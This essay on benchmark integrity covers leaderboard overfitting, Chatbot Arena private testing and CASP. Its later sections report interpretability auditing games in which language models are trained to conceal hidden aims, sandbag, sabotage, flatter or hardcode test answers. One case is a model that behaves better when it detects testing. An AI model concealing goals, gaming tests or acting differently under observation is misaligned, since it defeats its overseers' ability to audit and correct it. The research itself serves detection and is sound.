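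A team can tune its program to the public examples, but this won't help it win. In a contest on Higgs boson data, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants could not see private scores during a contest, so adaptive overfitting should have raised only the public ones. The study looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy.

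They first plotted public against private accuracy for every submission. In all but one contest, the trend stayed close to the line of equal accuracy. They then looked at the top 10 per cent of submissions by public score, where tuning should have had the most effect. In the four contests with the most submissions, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

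Finally, they calculated how large the gaps would be if the examples had been divided at random. Many gaps were larger, most noticeably among the top submissions and least among each team's first submission, which suggests mild adaptive overfitting. But with about 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Five contests had an average gap of more than two points. One of them had not divided its examples at random. The other four had little test data: one had a public set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, although small test sets make it easier. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, far more than the 50 to about 1,200 in MIB's private sets.

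Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle applies its safeguards to its contests generally, so there are no unprotected contests for comparison. Entrants also have little reason to chase the public score when they know a hidden one will decide the prize, whereas researchers using an ordinary benchmark publish their public score.

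### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Kaggle's arrangement protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that shows a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, it would treat five versions of a birdsong program like this:

| Version | Score on the test set | Score needed to change the leaderboard | Score shown |
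|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2 | any | 80 |
| 2 | 80.6 | above 81 | 80 |
| 3 | 79.5 | above 81 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.3 | above 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 81.9 | above 82 | 81 |

The team cannot tell that version 2 did better than version 3, so it cannot separate slightly lucky versions from slightly unlucky ones, as the majority vote of coin-tossers requires. The score shown can rise at most 100 times, however many versions the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), instead of √(k/n).

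They tried the coin-tossers' attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. Ordinary scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for that many random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does not disrupt a normal ranking.

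*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a different method, an algorithm called the reusable holdout. A researcher who can see the training data but not the test data asks the algorithm for a program's score. If the program's scores on the two sets are within a threshold of each other, the algorithm returns the training score, which the researcher could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added.

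Suppose the threshold is two points. If a program scores 90 per cent on the training data and 89 on the test data, the algorithm returns 90. If the program scores 95 and 84, the algorithm might return 84.3. Each time the gap exceeds the threshold, the algorithm uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out. This could happen quickly with large neural networks, which often score close to 100 per cent on their training data.

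Neither algorithm seems to have been widely adopted. Blum and Hardt had not tried the Ladder in a live contest when they published it, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) still describes the older system of public and private leaderboards. The Ladder hides real improvements if they are small, and the results from Roelofs and colleagues also gave organisers little reason to switch.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder also offers less protection when a benchmark has several metrics, as SAEBench does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* simulated a deliberate attack on HELM Lite, a suite of language tasks, with up to 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker took first place without deserving it in 0.8 per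 cent of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 99.2 per cent. Ordinary developers may never exploit a leaderboard to this extent, but the experiment shows how much easier detailed scores can make it.

A third weakness is that one entrant may hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder's test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

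### The Baidu team's extra accounts

Teams can also get around a simple limit on submissions by using extra accounts. ImageNet's organisers let each team score its models against the withheld test labels twice a week. In a notice to researchers, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

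Baidu had announced a record error rate of 4.58 per cent, compared with 4.8 for Google and 4.94 for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). Repeated testing can produce leads of about this size. On 100,000 test images, an error rate of 4.6 per cent has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 200 equally good, independent models would have a measured error rate about 0.18 points below its true rate, or less if the models were similar. As the organisers pointed out, a team can also use the extra scores to choose what to work on next.

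The organisers noticed the irregular submissions on 14 May and told the researchers three days later. They said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu then dismissed the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

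### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. It turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, and Google tested 10 models in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic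 groups.

To show the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that sees both scores can benefit from the noise by publishing the higher one.

The two sides disagreed about how much a company gains by testing several versions of a model. Singh and colleagues first estimated from a simulation that testing 20 versions gains about 100 points, and a revised simulation gave about 50. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the original result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. They also argued that some versions really are better, and that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. When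 they simulated identical models, they found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

A later paper, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), supports the operators on the effect of luck alone, which it estimates at 10 points for 27 versions with a typical number of votes at launch. Even 10 points can matter near the top. Hays, Li and colleagues report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the first-ranked model won only 58 per cent of votes against the twentieth. This corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, so 10 points are worth about three places on average.

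### Unequal access to prompts

Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Including fully open-source models raises the open models' share to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9 per cent. The shares differ partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 per cent. Arena says it favours the best models to give visitors a better experience.

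Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. In a sample of Arena traffic, 7.3 per cent of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts for which a language model judges the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

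| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that the result is weak evidence about its own leaderboard because ArenaHard involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the leaderboard's. They call the gain overfitting, but most of it may be a real improvement at answering the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write. In that case the problem is validity, because people take the score as a measure of general quality.

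### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy. LMSYS (2024), which published the site's rules at the time, had announced in March 2024 that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena agreed to say explicitly that every developer may test several versions. The table compares Singh and colleagues' recommendations with the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

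| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer receives the scores of private versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Any developer may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire outdated or outclassed models, with no quotas |
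| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two other changes. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests between models that appear often. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This solves part of the problem because new votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones, but companies can still keep low scores private. Hays and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which each developer would rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradicted that ranking, the models concerned would all get the lowest of their scores. Submitting extra copies would then bring almost no advantage.

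### Faults that hidden data cannot fix

Private test sets, submission limits and the Ladder protect against adaptive overfitting. They cannot fix a metric that measures the wrong thing, because organisers apply the same metric to the hidden data, as MIB does with CPR.

Arena found a fault of this kind in a newer leaderboard for AI agents. The leaderboard's "steerability" score measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. The data came from users' own sessions, so there was no fixed test set for developers to overfit. Arena corrected the fault in September 2026 by also giving models credit for getting things right without a correction.

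## CASP and auditing games: blind tests with an answer that can be checked

Kaggle's organisers hide test labels that somebody already knows. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a protein science contest held every two years since 1994, can however use questions whose answers laboratories are still working out. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and entrants try to calculate that shape from the order of the amino acids. The closest equivalent in interpretability is the auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden aim into a language model and others try to find it.

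### How CASP works

Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences, entrants submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measured ones, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains. Entrants cannot tune a method to answers that nobody has published. The test set also renews itself, because laboratories would have measured these structures anyway. (WMT's organisers collect new texts every year too, but then need people to rate the translations.)

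The main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessor lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four shares, so shares of 60, 80, 92 and 100 per cent give 83. Other targets need other scores. For a complex of several proteins, assessors also check which amino acids touch where the proteins meet, since each protein could have the right shape but sit in the wrong place.

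Under CASP's 2026 rules, assessors cannot compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. Assessors may add new metrics, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria, so people can tell a change in accuracy from a change in scoring.

### AlphaFold and the plateau after it

In the early rounds of CASP, assessors mostly asked whether the methods were useful at all, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). Progress could be modest. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) lists, among the highlights of the seventh round, improvements over what a predictor could get from the single most similar known structure.

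In 2020 AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, raised the median GDT_TS of the best prediction for each target above 90. For many single proteins, the predictions matched experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. In 2022 entrants who built on AlphaFold made a similarly large improvement in predicting protein complexes. Progress had stalled by 2024, when 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions and accuracy on single proteins hardly changed.

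A flat score can mean that a problem is solved or that everyone is stuck. For single proteins, measurement error probably limits the scores. For complexes, the organisers think predictions can still improve, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem unsolved. The organisers then chose the 2026 categories to focus on what deep learning could not yet do.

| Type of target | Result in 2024 | Plan for 2026 |
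|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | close to the limit of experimental accuracy | only difficult cases, such as very large or viral proteins |
| Protein complexes | leading groups predicted just over half to high accuracy | a separate category for immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets |
| RNA | deep learning no better than older methods, and both poor without a known related structure | varied targets without known relatives |
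| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold3 beat every entrant, but only about half of its predictions were accurate enough for chemists | a wider range of realistic cases |

At the 2026 conference in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their candidates, according to Mao and Yang (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Rankings only compare the teams with one another, so these results don't establish whether the plateau has ended.

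### Whether the design led to the progress

There is good evidence that CASP measured progress correctly. AlphaFold2's success in 2020 could not have come from reusing a test set. The scores also compare each predicted structure with the measured one, which leaves less room for a misleading proxy. The predictions proved useful outside the contest too, since experimenters can sometimes use them to correct small errors in their own structures.

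CASP's results also count against exaggerated claims. In the 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest, deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA and DNA, a problem some people had claimed it had solved.

It is harder to show that CASP caused the progress. Deep learning needs examples, and single proteins have more measured structures than any other type of target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of examples is the main reason deep learning does badly on RNA. If they are right, a blind test is not enough without data, although CASP added RNA only in 2022 and has had less time to help there.

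The design also didn't stop entrants from converging on one method. Most methods in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, and in most categories the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. Entrants may have converged because AlphaFold works. But the organisers give people with other ideas a chance to win by moving the contest to problems where the leading method fails. For example, the best RNA group in 2024 combined deep learning with an older, physics-based method.

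CASP depends on a steady supply of unpublished structures, and the supply is uneven. The public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and CASP had too few targets to say much about molecules that switch between shapes. It also depends on its assessors, whose work Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe as enormous.

Blind tests also need funding. In July 2025, a forum user named [VENETO] boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would support CASP for about 12 months with a one-time gift. If that is right, Google DeepMind was helping to pay for the evaluation of its own methods, which makes the independence of the assessors more important.

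### Hiding an aim in a language model

No laboratory can measure what a language model is aiming at, so interpretability researchers have to train a known aim into a model to have an answer they can check. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

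Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting which latents were active. This use differs from the probing and steering tests on which sparse autoencoders did badly. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, and an investigator who doesn't know what to look for has none. A list of active latents may suggest where to start.

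Four teams are too few to show which tools matter most, and people cannot replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data.

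Other games have had mixed results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models as decoys, and their investigators classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, set an easier task, with models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

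### AuditBench: useful evidence that investigators miss

A method that finds one hidden aim may fail on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a larger collection of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, making up citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each version not to confess.

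The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in most runs it also gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools get text from the target in unusual ways. The agent can write the beginning of the target's answer, have the target write the user's message, or have it continue plain text. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

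| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The three text tools, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The three text tools, scaffolded | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or change activations all did worse than the scaffolded ones. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Five activation-based tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations.

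Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran the tool on fixed prompts and had a language model judge whether the tool's output revealed the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap".

Agents often neglect plain-text continuation, a good tool that they never used in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. They also follow false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents can also see good evidence without drawing the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles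 and code.

A benchmark that scores only a tool's output would miss all of this. SAEBench, for example, measures whether a latent matches a concept, not whether anyone can use the latent to find a problem. But part of the gap may come from a weak investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

AuditBench's scoring is also more lenient than a real audit. Investigators are not penalised for nine wrong guesses, and because every model has a planted behaviour, they never have to decide that a model is harmless. Taylor and colleagues used decoys to test that judgement.

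### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

AuditBench fits the approach that Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted in 2025, after it made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The team relies on proxy tasks because its safety goals concern future models, which it cannot test yet. It tries simple methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and uses a more complex method only if it performs better. Researchers without a clear goal may explore, but the team advises them to choose a tentative task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider.

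One of the team's examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent on a standard test, but it seemed to detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Steering is one of the simplest interpretability methods, and the researchers did not need a full explanation of how the model worked to use it.

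However, researchers can over-optimise a proxy task just as they can a trade-off curve. DeepMind's team recognises this and advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their tasks and to change any that no longer track the goal. But researchers need other evidence about the goal to notice when a task has stopped tracking it, and they used a proxy because they lacked such evidence.

Auditing games already show early signs of the problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges testing its agent on the same game used to develop it. Sheshadri and colleagues were more careful, setting aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. But their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping comes from one of those 12, a model with a bias against AI regulation. Their agent recognised the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. Three other tools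 did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. The researchers had used the set of 12 to choose how to filter the autoencoder's latents, so its success may not carry over to a new model. CASP's entrants have less opportunity for this kind of tuning, because each round uses new structures that neither they nor the organisers designed.

A reader of the DeepMind team's proposal raised a different objection, in effect a warning about lock-in. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance which practical task their work would improve, so judging all research by such tasks might discourage work that leads to breakthroughs. Allowing a few days of exploration before choosing a task only partly answers this objection. The team would reply that time is short and that today's models offer quick feedback.

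### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The usual worry about planted behaviours is that they are too easy to find. Researchers normally plant one by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in its activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, and used seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a stage at the end.

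Four interpretability methods often did worse on these realistic versions, and much worse still on most models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Otherwise, which training method made a behaviour easiest or hardest to detect depended on the behaviour, the interpretability method and the underlying model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that success on current planted models is doubtful evidence of success on real ones. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ in larger ones.

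Careless planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models from Pando that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged their ability to chat and changed how they reasoned. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method and applied the logit lens, which translates activations inside a model into the words they favour. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. These are correlations for one tool, but they show that a planted behaviour can be unrealistically hard to find as well as unrealistically easy.

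Some models used in auditing games barely show the behaviour that investigators are supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models, using versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did. If an investigator fails on one of the other six, the cause may be the model rather than the tool.

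Researchers can depend less on any one kind of model with a planted behaviour by using several, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with four. The average success rate across their tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which type is closest to a future model with a problem that nobody planted. Anthropic's auditing agents have also found behaviours that were not planted, including a state in Claude 4 that the company calls "spiritual bliss". Researchers can confirm such a discovery by testing the model, but they cannot count the natural behaviours that the agents missed.
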